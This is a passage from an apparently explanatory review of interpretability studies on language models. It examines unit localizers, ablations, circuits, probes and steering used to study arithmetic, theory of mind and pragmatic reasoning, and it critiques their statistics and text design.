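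Multiplying all of a unit's values by 20 leaves t unchanged, so size alone can't explain why an outlier unit is selected. Its values must also differ consistently between the two sets of texts. But zeroing an outlier can do far more harm than zeroing an ordinary unit with the same t. Suppose one unit averages 2.0 on target texts and 1.2 on control texts, another averages 40.8 and 40.0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Their t-values are equal, but zeroing moves the first by one or two standard deviations and the second by about 40.

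The damage also spreads to other coordinates, because these models rescale the whole stream before each attention and MLP part. If ten of 4,096 coordinates are 20 times as large as each of the others, they contribute about half of the vector's squared length. Zeroing them therefore makes every other coordinate about 40% larger after rescaling.

Averaging over tokens could put outliers at either end of the arithmetic ranking. Suppose a coordinate has a value of 100 at the first token and zero at all others. Its average is 8.3 in a text of 12 tokens and 6.3 in one of 16, so the average depends only on the length of the text. Hanna and colleagues note that some models split numbers into single digits, and in those models 151 + 192 takes more tokens than 7 + 15. The coordinate would then have a large negative t and join the bottom units. If its value at the first token were −100, it would join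 the top units.

This might explain why removing the bottom units hurt performance on MATH so much, and why arithmetic units mattered so much for false-belief questions. It is a conjecture, but would be easy to check by comparing the typical size of the selected units with that of other units in the same layers.

### Circuits in place of selected units

Hanna and colleagues also object that ablation can show only that a model needs some of the selected units, not that those units are enough for the task. They therefore look for circuits, which are small sets of connections between a model's parts that preserve its performance when researchers disrupt all the others.

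The researchers studied five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on ten main tasks. Five tasks, which they call formal, concern linguistic form, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" or forming the plural of an invented noun. The other five, which they call functional, concern the use of language, such as naming a country's capital or remembering which object is in which box. No task involves beliefs or speakers' intentions, because language models are generally poor at social reasoning and finding circuits works best on tasks that a model performs well.

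Each example comes with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet". The method treats every attention head (one of several units of attention within a layer) and every MLP as a node, and every route from one node to a later one as an edge. Disrupting the edges one at a time would require a run of the model for each, so Hanna and colleagues estimate the effect of an edge from node u to node v as

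(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥm

The first term is the change in u's output between the normal and the corrupted text. The second is the sensitivity of the task score m to v's input. This sensitivity is computed at several points between the two texts, since a single point often gives a poor estimate.

They then rank the edges by the absolute size of the estimate and keep the smallest number that recovers at least 85% of the model's performance. With m_C for the circuit's score and m₀ for the score on fully corrupted input, the recovered share, called faithfulness, is

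F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

Suppose the intact model gives plural verbs a probability 0.8 higher than singular ones, and corrupted input changes this difference to −0.6. A circuit that scores 0.6 then has a faithfulness of (0.6 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6), or 0.86, and passes. The circuits were small, averaging from 0.71% of a model's edges for verb agreement to 3.00% for recalling the colours of objects.

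To compare two circuits, Hanna and colleagues divided the number of edges the circuits share by the number that appear in either. They also ran each circuit on the other's task and measured its faithfulness there. The table gives medians.

| Circuits compared | Shared edges | Faithfulness on the other's task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
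| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Two random circuits of these sizes would share less than 0.02 of their edges, so the overlap is above chance but small. Formal tasks share little more with each other than with functional tasks, which weakens the case for a single language network. Circuits do transfer better within a group than between groups (right-hand column), which lends the idea some support. But with a median of 0.14, a circuit typically recovers only a seventh of the model's performance on another task from the same group.

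Hanna and colleagues report that the edges shared by all the circuits start and end at every depth. They had considered that these edges might lie in early layers, where a shared stage could process the words before separate systems took over. Most of the shared edges connect one MLP to another. Some spread is unavoidable, because a circuit has to lead from the input to the output. But a circuit could do that while skipping most layers, yet each of these includes every MLP in its model.

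This is evidence against reading a depth profile as a list of the layers that take part in a task. A localizer subtracts the activity that two sets of texts have in common, so an MLP that is equally active on both will not show up in the profile. The profile can therefore peak in the last layers even if every earlier layer is essential to the task.

### What defenders of the localizer can reply

In AlKhamissi and colleagues' experiments, zeroing random units lowered language scores by about two points, while zeroing the language units lowered them by almost 30. This is the best reply to the general objection against zeroing, because if unusual inputs were enough to badly harm a model, zeroing random units should have done so too.

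This reply is weaker against the objection about outliers, because a random draw contains few outliers. But the language units also respond to sentences and word lists in roughly the same pattern as human language areas. The size of outliers gives no reason to expect that pattern, though they might happen to follow it. Comparing the language units with random units of similar size would help settle whether the objection holds.

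Han and colleagues give further reason to think that zeroing does not cause all of the harm. In their six models, disrupting the top MLP neurons for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind and by 2.5% on tasks of other kinds. They usually replaced a neuron's activity with its value on an alternative version of the problem, but found similar results when they used means or zeros. However, zeroing an MLP neuron is a milder change than zeroing a coordinate of the residual stream, because it removes one contribution from one layer rather than everything accumulated at that coordinate.

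Four of the six models also appear in Jamaa and colleagues' experiment: Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B. So a lack of specialized parts in these models probably doesn't explain the localizer's failure. Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, while the localizer chooses units by their difference in activity. Han and colleagues' tests were also closer to the texts used for selection. For example, some of the transfer within formal reasoning is between sums in digits and the same kind of sums in words.

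Both localizer groups partly blame their texts and call for better ones. More stories should help with false belief, because with only ten per set, chance strongly affects which units are selected. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that belief units chosen with 100 texts per condition mattered more than control units, although they also changed how they read and selected the units. But too few texts can't fully explain the failures, because the arithmetic localizer already had 100 problems per set and failed as well. It more likely failed because it contrasts large numbers with small ones, which has little to do with most of what MATH tests.

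Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks. For social reasoning, they propose a second contrast from brain research, with 48 stories about physical or emotional pain and 48 versions without the pain. Researchers would keep only the units that respond in both contrasts. That should remove units that respond to an incidental detail in one set of stories, such as a ball game in a false-belief story.

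### What remains of a depth profile

Removing the selected units may leave the task unharmed for several reasons, which have different implications for the depth profile. If the units were selected by chance, the profile is worthless. If they respond to the contrast but the model doesn't use them for the task, the profile correctly shows where the activity occurs but is misleading about which layers the task depends on. If other units hold the same information and compensate, the profile may still show the layers the task depends on. Repeating the selection on new texts can rule out chance, but distinguishing the other two explanations requires also disrupting the units that might compensate.

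The most likely problem with the false-belief profile is chance, because it comes from only ten stories. The arithmetic clusters are more credible as a map of activity because each set had 100 problems. They probably mark layers where the size or length of the numbers strongly affects the residual stream, but there is little reason to think that models calculate there.

Removing all the selected units at once can show that the set matters, but not that the layers with the most selected units contribute most to the task. A few units in layers that hold only a small share of the set could cause most of the damage. If 46% of the units are in the last three layers, researchers need to remove that group alone, separately remove the same number of selected units from earlier layers, and compare the damage. Neither AlKhamissi and colleagues nor Jamaa and colleagues split their ablations by depth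 in this way.

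## Communicative intent in the last layers, beliefs in the middle and late ones

Tsvilodub and colleagues repeated the search for belief units with ten times as many stories per condition as AlKhamissi and colleagues had used, and added three other kinds of social reasoning. Removing the belief units they found lowered scores on social tasks more than removing control units did. Removing the communicative-intent units from the last layers did no more harm than removing the controls. The researchers could not explain this result.

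### One mechanism or two

Tsvilodub and colleagues wanted to know whether language models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Mapping layers was not their main aim. According to the functional integration hypothesis, the two abilities share a substantial part of their mechanisms, while the functional specialization hypothesis is that they rely on different ones. The researchers expect the truth to lie somewhere between the two.

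A language model could plausibly use the same mechanism to recognize irony and to track beliefs. When someone in a traffic jam says "Great, we'll be early", the listener has to notice that the speaker doesn't believe it and doesn't expect to be believed. Predicting where Tom will look for his keys also requires keeping his beliefs apart from the facts. Because a model has a limited number of parameters, training might favour a shared mechanism. But the architecture doesn't require one, and a model may be able to recognize irony with less computation, for example by detecting praise in an unpleasant situation.

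Brain imaging suggests that some of these mechanisms are shared in people. Hauptman, Blank and Fedorenko (2023), in *Non-literal language processing is jointly supported*, combined 74 fMRI experiments covering 1,430 participants. Each experiment compared non-literal language, such as irony, metaphor or indirect requests, with a more literal version. The strongest differences were mainly in the language and theory of mind networks. The multiple demand network, which responds to difficulty in general, did not seem to play a special role. By analogy, we expect pragmatic reasoning in a model to overlap only partly with theory of mind, because pragmatic reasoning also depends on ordinary language processing.

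### What the test scores show

The researchers first compared the scores of 48 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatic ones, which include questions about sarcasm, metaphor and indirect answers. A model's answer was the option with the highest average log-probability per token, so that long options were not at a disadvantage.

Models that did well on theory of mind also tended to do well on pragmatics (r = 0.68), with scores on one accounting for about 46% of the variance in scores on the other. But larger models did better on both, and such a correlation would appear even if the two abilities had nothing in common except that both improve with scale.

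Tsvilodub and colleagues predicted models' pragmatic accuracy with two regressions, both of which included model size and whether the model had been fine-tuned. One also included accuracy on two language benchmarks, BLiMP for grammar and SNLI for whether one sentence follows from another. The other included theory-of-mind accuracy instead and predicted held-out scores significantly better.

This suggests that size and grammar don't fully explain the link. But most of the theory-of-mind and pragmatic datasets present a short situation followed by a multiple-choice question, and the theory-of-mind average draws on 22 datasets while the language average draws on two. The theory-of-mind score could therefore just be a better measure of how well a model follows a story and picks an answer.

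A third analysis found no difference in accuracy between the two kinds of task after controlling for the models' properties. The estimate was −0.03, but its 95% interval ran from −0.74 to 0.67. If these values are log-odds, as is usual for this type of regression, the interval includes a difference as large as 50% versus 66% accuracy. Even a precise estimate of zero would be weak evidence about shared mechanisms, because a benchmark's difficulty depends on how its designers wrote the questions.

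### Four localizers taken from brain research

The researchers adapted material from four fMRI studies to examine the models' internal activity. One of these studies, *Mentalizing in an economic games context is associated with enhanced activation* (Chang, Armaos et al., 2023), linked reasoning about other players to the left temporoparietal junction, a core region of the human theory-of-mind network. The table summarizes one target and one control text from each resulting suite.

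| Suite | Target text | Control text |
|---|---|---|
| LatentBeliefs | Mia moves Tom's keys from a bowl to a drawer while he is out. "Tom will first look for his keys in the": bowl / drawer | A printed bus schedule is out of date. "On the printed schedule, Route 9 departs": earlier / later |
| CommunicativeIntent | Luca and Giulia are stuck in traffic on the way to a wedding. Luca sighs: "Great, we'll be early." "Was this": literal / deceitful / ironic / meaningless | Elena burns the toast and tells her partner: "I'll make another one." Same question and options |
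| GameBeliefs | Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns this into 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. "Ben evidently believes that": a glitch reduced the offer / Nora is trying to cheat him | Same story. "Ben will now have": 1 euro / 0 euros |
| MoralIntent | Anna believes that a rock ledge will collapse and urges her friend onto it. The friend dies. "Urging her friend onto the ledge was": permissible / forbidden | Anna steps onto the ledge herself while taking a photo and dies. "Stepping onto the ledge was": a good idea / a bad idea |

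Two of the suites contain more than one kind of target and control. LatentBeliefs also has target stories about desires, such as one about a coach who wants to practise outdoors. Its other controls describe a person's clothes, an animal or object, or a mechanical event such as a bottle bursting in a freezer. CommunicativeIntent also has target stories about deceit, such as one in which an employee praises his manager's dull poetry reading. Its second kind of control ends with an irrelevant remark, as when someone answers a question about eggs by saying where the station is.

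GPT-5 wrote 1,400 texts, 100 for each of the 14 conditions, working from five examples at a time. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the new texts with the originals using vectors that summarize a text's content. The two groups separated clearly only in the descriptions of people, where GPT-5 had included habits as well as appearance. This is a useful check that the new texts resemble the originals, but it does not test whether target and control texts match each other, which matters more for a localizer.

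The new texts in CommunicativeIntent seem to have lost an important part of the matching in the human study they are based on, *Neural correlates underlying the comprehension of deceitful and ironic communicative intentions* (Bosco, Parola and colleagues, 2017). That study ended four different stories with the same sentence, "It's a beautiful day!", so that only the context made it sincere, deceitful, ironic or meaningless. GPT-5 wrote the new stories for each condition separately, and the published examples all end with different remarks. Both target examples contain an enthusiastic remark and neither control does. If that is typical, a unit that responds to enthusiasm will look like a unit for communicative intent.

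MoralIntent has a similar problem. Only the target story mentions what Anna believes, but she also harms someone else in it, while in the control story she harms only herself. The localizer therefore can't separate units that respond to her beliefs from units that respond to harm to another person.

### From recorded activity to selected units

The researchers recorded every unit at the last token before the answer. For models with a chat format, they placed the start of the answer in the model's turn and stopped just before the missing words. In the story about the keys, the recording would come at the end of "Tom will first look for his keys in the", where the next word should be "bowl".

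This creates a problem for GameBeliefs. Its target and control stories are identical, which makes it the best matched of the four suites up to the question. But in the example, the target text ends with "believes that" and the control text with "will now have". A unit could respond differently to the two texts without having anything to do with beliefs, either because it responds to the preceding word or because a clause should come next in one case and a sum of money in the other. CommunicativeIntent avoids this problem by using the same question every time, although its target and control texts then require different answer words.

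For the two suites with paired stories, the researchers used a paired t-test. It takes the difference d between a unit's values on the two texts of each pair and computes

t = mean(d) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. Variation between stories largely cancels out, so even a small effect of the question can produce a large t.

LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent have several sets of target and control texts, and the researchers scored units in two ways. The simple score pools the sets:

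m = t(all target texts, all control texts)

The minimum score compares each target set j with each control set k and keeps the lowest result:

m = min over j, k of t(target set j, control set k)

A unit that responds to false beliefs but not to desires can do well on the simple score but will do badly on the minimum score. LatentBeliefs has eight pairings and CommunicativeIntent has four. Combining the two suites gives 24.

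The published rule mishandles negative values because it ranks units by the absolute value of m. A unit with t-values of 6, 5, 4 and −7 has a minimum of −7 and would rank above a unit with a value of 6 in all four pairings. The code probably treats signs more strictly, because with 24 pairings the rule as written should select a great many units, yet the combined localizer often selected fewer than 1% of a model's units.

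The researchers used eight localizers, each of which selected at most 1% of a model's units. Five used the simple score (one for each suite and one for all suites pooled), and three used the minimum score. The researchers applied them to 20 models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, in the Llama, Qwen-2.5, Falcon-3 and Gemma-2 families. Each family includes base models, trained only to predict text, and fine-tuned versions.

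### The depth profiles

Tsvilodub and colleagues report the depth profiles only in plots and words, without percentages. The units for CommunicativeIntent are concentrated in the last layers. Those for LatentBeliefs are in the middle to late layers, whereas the earlier study with ten stories found a much flatter profile. GameBeliefs has a profile similar to LatentBeliefs. The patterns look much the same in models of different sizes, though the researchers did not test this statistically.

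Comparing intent with belief is more informative than comparing two separate studies, because the models, the place of recording and the number of texts per condition were the same. None of these can explain why intent peaks later. But the form of the question differed between the suites. In CommunicativeIntent the model labels a remark with one of four fixed words, while in LatentBeliefs it completes a sentence about the story. The later peak could therefore come from labelling as much as from understanding the speaker.

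To check that the selected units were not due to chance, the researchers repeated the selection ten times. Each time, they chose units using 90% of the texts and tested whether those units still differed between conditions on the other 10%. The results below show how many repetitions typically succeeded across models.

| Localizer | Significant repetitions out of 10 |
|---|---|
| GameBeliefs, MoralIntent, all suites pooled | 9 or more |
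| LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent, simple score | 8 or more |
| LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent, minimum score | 5 to 7 |

A coding error kept the combined localizer out of this check. Chance is unlikely to explain the results for the others, since a comparison with no real difference would succeed about once in 20 attempts. The minimum score may have succeeded less often partly because requiring a unit to pass every pairing leaves smaller differences.

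But the check cannot detect a flaw that all the texts share. If the GameBeliefs units respond to the wording of the question, they will do so on new texts too, and we would expect the same excellent result. The check also tests the selected units as a group, so it does not show how precisely the shape of a depth profile repeats.

### Removing the units

For each localizer, Tsvilodub and colleagues set the units it selected to zero and tested the model again. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of units with scores near zero. They call these units "least active", which is somewhat misleading.

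They used only datasets on which the intact model scored above chance, which left 19 to 24 datasets per model. This avoids a weakness of the earlier experiments, some of which tested models that could not do the task. One dataset, BigToM, also gives credit only if the model answers both the false-belief and the true-belief version correctly, so a model that always names an object's actual location gets no credit.

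The results come from a regression whose coefficients are most naturally read as changes in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is accuracy. In the tables below, a positive coefficient means that removing the units lowered accuracy. If a model scores 70%, a coefficient of 0.25 means its accuracy falls to about 65%, and a coefficient of 0.50 means it falls to about 59%. The brackets give 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

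Averaged over all models and localizers, removing the selected units lowered accuracy on theory of mind by 0.25 [0.14, 0.35] and on pragmatics by 0.30 [0.20, 0.39]. About three quarters of this drop also occurred in the control, where the researchers removed units that did not respond to the contrast. The differences from the control were 0.06 [0.02, 0.11] and 0.07 [0.02, 0.12], which would be between one and two percentage points for a model at 70% accuracy.

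Removing the units had an estimated effect of 0.13 [−0.10, 0.35] on the two language benchmarks. Tsvilodub and colleagues count this as support for their prediction that general language ability would stay intact, which is generous because the interval includes values larger than the estimated harm to theory of mind. The direct difference between pragmatics and language was 0.17 [−0.07, 0.41], so they could not establish that the units matter more for pragmatics than for language in general. The intervals are wide partly because there were only two language benchmarks. The regression also has no term for individual datasets, so differences in difficulty between datasets add to the uncertainty, even though each dataset was the same before and after the ablation.

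The averages hide large differences between localizers. In the next table, the two middle columns show how much further accuracy fell with the selected units turned off than with the control units turned off. The last column compares the model with the selected units turned off to the intact model.

| Localizer | Theory of mind, against control | Pragmatics, against control | Language, against intact model |
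|---|---|---|---|
| GameBeliefs | 0.49 [0.36, 0.61] | 0.50 [0.39, 0.63] | 0.36 [0.06, 0.64] |
| LatentBeliefs, simple | 0.27 [0.14, 0.40] | 0.22 [0.09, 0.34] | 0.20 [−0.10, 0.50] |
| LatentBeliefs, minimum | 0.14 [0.00, 0.27] | 0.15 [0.02, 0.28] | 0.18 [−0.12, 0.47] |
| All suites, simple | −0.05 [−0.19, 0.08] | 0.05 [−0.07, 0.17] | 0.10 [−0.19, 0.40] |
| Both suites combined, minimum | −0.04 [−0.17, 0.09] | −0.10 [−0.22, 0.03] | 0.04 [−0.26, 0.33] |
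| CommunicativeIntent, simple | −0.05 [−0.19, 0.08] | −0.05 [−0.18, 0.07] | 0.03 [−0.26, 0.32] |
| CommunicativeIntent, minimum | −0.12 [−0.24, 0.02] | −0.13 [−0.26, −0.01] | 0.03 [−0.27, 0.33] |
| MoralIntent | −0.11 [−0.24, 0.02] | −0.08 [−0.20, 0.05] | 0.08 [−0.22, 0.38] |

Only GameBeliefs and the two versions of LatentBeliefs selected units that mattered more than their controls. GameBeliefs had by far the largest effect, and the overall result depends on it. The eight differences average 0.07 for both theory of mind and pragmatics, in line with the published overall effects. Without GameBeliefs, the average falls to about 0.01 for each.

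GameBeliefs is also the only localizer whose removal clearly lowered language scores, by 0.36, which would take a model from 70% to about 62%. Its effect on pragmatics was not clearly larger than its effect on language, with a difference of 0.22 [−0.09, 0.55]. We might expect both results if many of its units respond to the wording just before the answer and help predict what kind of phrase comes next. These units may still help with reasoning about other players, but the experiment doesn't separate the two roles.

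The evidence from LatentBeliefs is better. Its target and control questions both vary from story to story, so no single difference in wording is likely to explain which units were selected. Removing those units clearly harmed both theory of mind and pragmatics more than removing the controls did, and the two effects were similar in size. This is the study's strongest support for functional integration, because the researchers selected the units without using any ironic or deceitful remarks. Measured against the intact model, the harm to language was 0.20, which was not significant. The harm to pragmatics on the same measure was 0.39, but the interval for the difference between the two harms also includes zero.

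The minimum score was meant to be the stricter method, but the researchers found no credible difference between the two methods in how much damage the ablations did. Half of the selected units were the same under both scores for LatentBeliefs, and about two thirds were the same for CommunicativeIntent. There was also no credible difference between small, medium and large models, although the intervals do not rule out moderate differences.

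### Minds or changing facts

A reader of a false-belief story has to remember where the keys were, where they are now and who saw them move, but only the last of these is about minds. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore tested 13 of the models on entity tracking, giving them 670 descriptions of numbered boxes with different contents and asking what was in a given box. The researchers also tested analogies between words and between stories.

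Removing the units from LatentBeliefs and GameBeliefs hurt performance on entity tracking at least as much as on theory of mind and pragmatics. Averaged across models, entity tracking was the most affected of all the tasks. The effect on analogies was smaller or less consistent, so the units do not seem to support every kind of difficult reasoning. The researchers conclude that theory of mind and pragmatics may share mechanisms for entity tracking as well as social mechanisms.

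The result also allows a simpler interpretation, in which the shared units do no social reasoning. They might instead help the model track where objects are. Removing such units would lower scores on the boxes, on false-belief stories and on any pragmatic question that depends on the details of a situation. The localizer would readily select them, because many false-belief stories involve an object that moves, while most of the control texts do not. Among the controls, only the stories about outdated photographs and schedules, a quarter of the total, also involve an old and a new state of affairs. The minimum score should reduce this problem, because it requires a unit to distinguish belief stories from these controls as well, and removing the units selected with it did have a somewhat smaller effect.

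A fairer test would use control stories in which objects move as often as in the target stories but everyone sees the move. Units that only track objects would then respond equally to both. Until someone runs such a test, the ablations are stronger evidence for shared mechanisms than for the idea that those mechanisms represent other minds.

### Why the communicative-intent units had no specific effect

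Removing the units selected by CommunicativeIntent hurt performance no more than removing the control units did. With the minimum score, removing the controls was credibly worse for pragmatics. If theory of mind and pragmatics share mechanisms, the CommunicativeIntent units should have been the most likely to matter for both. The pragmatic tests even included questions about deceit for all 20 models and about irony for 18. Tsvilodub and colleagues call the lack of the predicted effect puzzling and do not explain it.

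The control units account for part of the pattern. The effect of removing the controls alone equals the total effect of removing the selected units minus the difference between the two ablations.

| Localizer | Theory of mind, selected off | Theory of mind, control off | Pragmatics, selected off | Pragmatics, control off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameBeliefs | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| LatentBeliefs, simple | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
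| CommunicativeIntent, simple | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| MoralIntent | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Removing the communicative-intent units did lower accuracy on both kinds of task compared with the intact model, with intervals that exclude zero. But their controls did more harm than the controls for the two belief suites, even though all the controls were chosen by the same rule.

One possible reason is that the controls were in different layers, since Tsvilodub and colleagues did not match them to the selected units by depth. If most of the selected units are in the last layers and many of the controls are earlier, removing the controls disturbs the input to many more layers, which would bias the comparison against CommunicativeIntent.

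This can't be the whole explanation. Compared with the intact model, removing the communicative-intent units lowered theory-of-mind performance less than half as much as removing the belief units did. If the controls for the communicative-intent units had been as harmless as those for LatentBeliefs, the difference between removing the units and removing their controls would have been 0.07 for theory of mind and 0.06 for pragmatics. These effects are small, and with intervals as wide as the study's, they would not have been distinguishable from zero.

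Averaging could also have hidden an effect limited to irony and deceit. For Llama-3.1-8B, the pragmatic score averages 12 datasets, and only three are about irony, sarcasm or deceit. Others test whether a model understands words such as "here" and "there", or what a sentence presupposes. An effect of 0.20 on those three and none on the other nine would average 0.05, which is within the interval for CommunicativeIntent. Reporting the three datasets separately would show whether this happened.

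The texts may also have been poorly suited to finding theory-of-mind units. In the study by Bosco and colleagues, irony activated the left temporoparietal junction, a core theory-of-mind region, more than literal speech did, but deceit did not. Irony and deceit both activated frontal areas that the study links to choosing between meanings and resolving conflicts between what a speaker says and knows. The analysis included only 18 people, so it may have missed an effect of deceit. Still, half of the target texts in CommunicativeIntent come from the deceit condition, which produced no clear response in the left temporoparietal junction.

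The two experiments also differ in when the answer options appeared. Bosco and colleagues measured brain activity while participants read the final remark, and showed the four options only several seconds later. Tsvilodub and colleagues gave the model the options first and recorded its activity just before it had to name one. The human data therefore mostly reflect understanding the remark, while the model's activity may reflect understanding it, choosing a label, or both. If many of the selected units only help the model choose between words such as "ironic" and "literal", removing them should do little harm to its performance on tests with other answers.

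## Beliefs and non-literal meaning traced with probes and circuit analysis

Tsvilodub and colleagues recorded activity only at the last token before the answer. If a model computes a character's belief while processing the story, their map shows the result only after attention has copied it to that token. Probes and circuit analysis can track information across tokens as well as layers. Studies using these methods find several steps of belief tracking in the middle layers, followed by a separate step that retrieves the answer.

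### Reading and steering a character's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained probes on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" follows the story. They trained one set of probes to classify the statement as true or false from the viewpoint of an all-knowing observer, and another set to do so from Noor's viewpoint. Each probe used its head's activation at the last token.

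Many heads outside the first layers supported the observer's judgement. For Noor's judgement, most heads were no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

The second judgement is harder for a reason that makes the result more informative. The swap always happens, so the observer's answer depends only on which milk the statement names. Noor's answer depends on a combination:

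| | Statement says almond | Statement says oat |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | true for Noor | false for Noor |
| Noor misses the swap | false for Noor | true for Noor |

Neither the milk nor what Noor saw predicts the answer alone, and neither does a weighted sum of the two, so a linear probe can succeed only after the model has combined them in some other way. This result is therefore better evidence than most probe results that the middle layers perform real inference, although the model could simply be comparing "saw it" with "new milk".

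Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the work to 12 Pythia and Llama-2 models, probing the residual stream instead of single heads. Probes could generally read the observer's judgement from the first layers, with 95% accuracy even in a model of 70 million parameters. The character's judgement became readable at intermediate layers, and only in some models. Probes for it reached about 80% accuracy in Llama-2-13B but about 60% in Pythia-12B, which is of similar size but was trained on far less text. If the wording of the stories were enough for the probes, they should have scored about the same on both models.

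Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, so the high scores don't come from the probes' many adjustable weights. But adding ten random tokens before the statement lowered accuracy on the character's belief, and so did adding a clarification that the statement referred to the end of the story, which should have helped. Accuracy on the observer's judgement was robust to both changes.

Both groups also steered the models, adding a vector to the models' activity to see whether the answers changed. Zhu and colleagues pushed the most informative heads in the direction that their probes associated with "true for the character, false for the observer". The table gives accuracy in percent. "Both" is the share of scenarios for which the model answers both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly.

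| Model and method | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unsteered | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, heads steered | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, unsteered | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, heads steered | 63 | 74 | 38 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat, unsteered | 84 | 56 | 47 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat, residual stream steered | 97 | 94 | 91 |

Steering along random directions left Mistral's false-belief score at 33%, so the direction matters. In DeepSeek, steering raised the score on false beliefs but lowered it on true ones, and the last column hardly changed. Steering mostly made that model more likely to name the outdated fact.

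Bortoletto and colleagues produced the much larger improvement in Llama-2-13B-chat by adding the average difference in activity between positive and negative completions of the same stories. True-belief answers improved too, so this vector may partly strengthen a general preference for correct answers. Both results show that belief-related activity can influence the answer, but not how the model computes the belief.

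### How a model looks up who believes what

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out a sequence of steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. They used short stories such as "Bob fills a bottle with beer. Then Carla fills a cup with coffee," followed by a question such as "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?"

1. At layers 20 to 34, the tokens "Bob" and "bottle" carry a marker of order in addition to their meaning. Bob is the first character and the bottle is the first object.
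2. Attention copies both markers to the token "beer", which has its own marker as the first drink. By layers 33 to 38, the vector at "beer" links the first character, the first object and the first drink.
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle again, and their markers reach the final token by layer 34. They match the markers stored at "beer", so attention from the final token goes there. It brings back the marker "first drink" without the word "beer". The final token carries this marker at layers 34 to 52.
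4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses "first drink" to find the token "beer" again, and this time copies the word.

Prakash and colleagues call each such retrieval a lookback. It relies on the ordinary arithmetic of attention, in which a token t gives an earlier token s the weight

α(t→s) ∝ exp(q_t · k_s / √d)

The vector q_t is computed from the stream at t and k_s from the stream at s, and each has d entries. When q_t and k_s contain matching markers, their dot product is large and most of the attention from t goes to s.

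The best evidence for steps 3 and 4 comes from activation patching. Suppose the question is about Carla's cup, so the answer is "coffee", the second drink. A second story mentions Carla first and has her fill the cup with tea. The researchers copied the final token's vector from the second story into the first. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the vector already contained the word. When they did it at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the first story but the wrong answer for both stories. This makes sense only if the vector carried "first drink" and the model then looked up the first drink in the story it was reading. The effect was consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

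Other stories state who can see whom. If Carla can see Bob, the correct answer about her belief changes from "unknown" to "beer". Patching the sentence about visibility changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, neither patch worked alone, but the two together did. The researchers infer that a further lookback at layers 24 to 31 connects the question to the visibility sentence. They are less sure what information it brings back, but it may be the marker of the character being watched.

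Nobody in these stories changes a drink after it is poured, so a character may not know what a container holds but never has a false belief about it. Prakash and colleagues therefore repeated some of the experiments on the stories about people like Noor. The final token again carried a marker at layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59. The model therefore follows the same procedure for both kinds of story, but the markers occupy different directions in the residual stream.

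The researchers found the same steps in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Of the 15 models they tested, only these two and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored above 80% both with and without the visibility sentences. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which appears in several of the localizer studies, scored 72% without them and 31% with them. A model that fails this often may not have a comparable procedure.

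### Storing a value and choosing whose view to report

In a false-belief story, a model must choose between two possible answers. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, separated how the model stores these answers from how it chooses between them. Their texts have the form "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

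Distributed alignment search trains a small set of directions in the residual stream so that swapping the activity along them between two texts also swaps the answers. Directions trained this way on only the believed colour controlled the real colour almost as well. In Qwen2.5-7B, this held at five layers between 25% and 75% of the model's depth, with 80% to 97% of the effect carrying over. These directions therefore store a colour without marking it as believed or real.

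By contrast, a probe applied to the colour words in the instruction-tuned version of the same model distinguished believed from real colours perfectly at every layer, including the first. This is unsurprising, since "believes" or "in reality" appears just before the colour. But the directions that control the answer don't use this information.

The choice between the two views depends on other directions at the last token of the question. Steele and colleagues copied the activity along these directions from a text about another object in another colour. In every case, the answer switched between the two colours in the original text, blue and red, and the colour from the other text never appeared. Removing the directions for belief from OLMo-2-7B lowered its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. This makes it unlikely that the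 search merely found directions that can force an answer but that the model doesn't normally use.

The texts state Anna's belief outright, but the researchers also tested beliefs that a model has to infer from what a character saw. The directions trained on stated beliefs largely controlled inferred ones too. But only inferred beliefs depended on whom the character saw, and changing this reversed 99% of the answers in Qwen2.5-7B.

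### Beliefs, photographs and Python code

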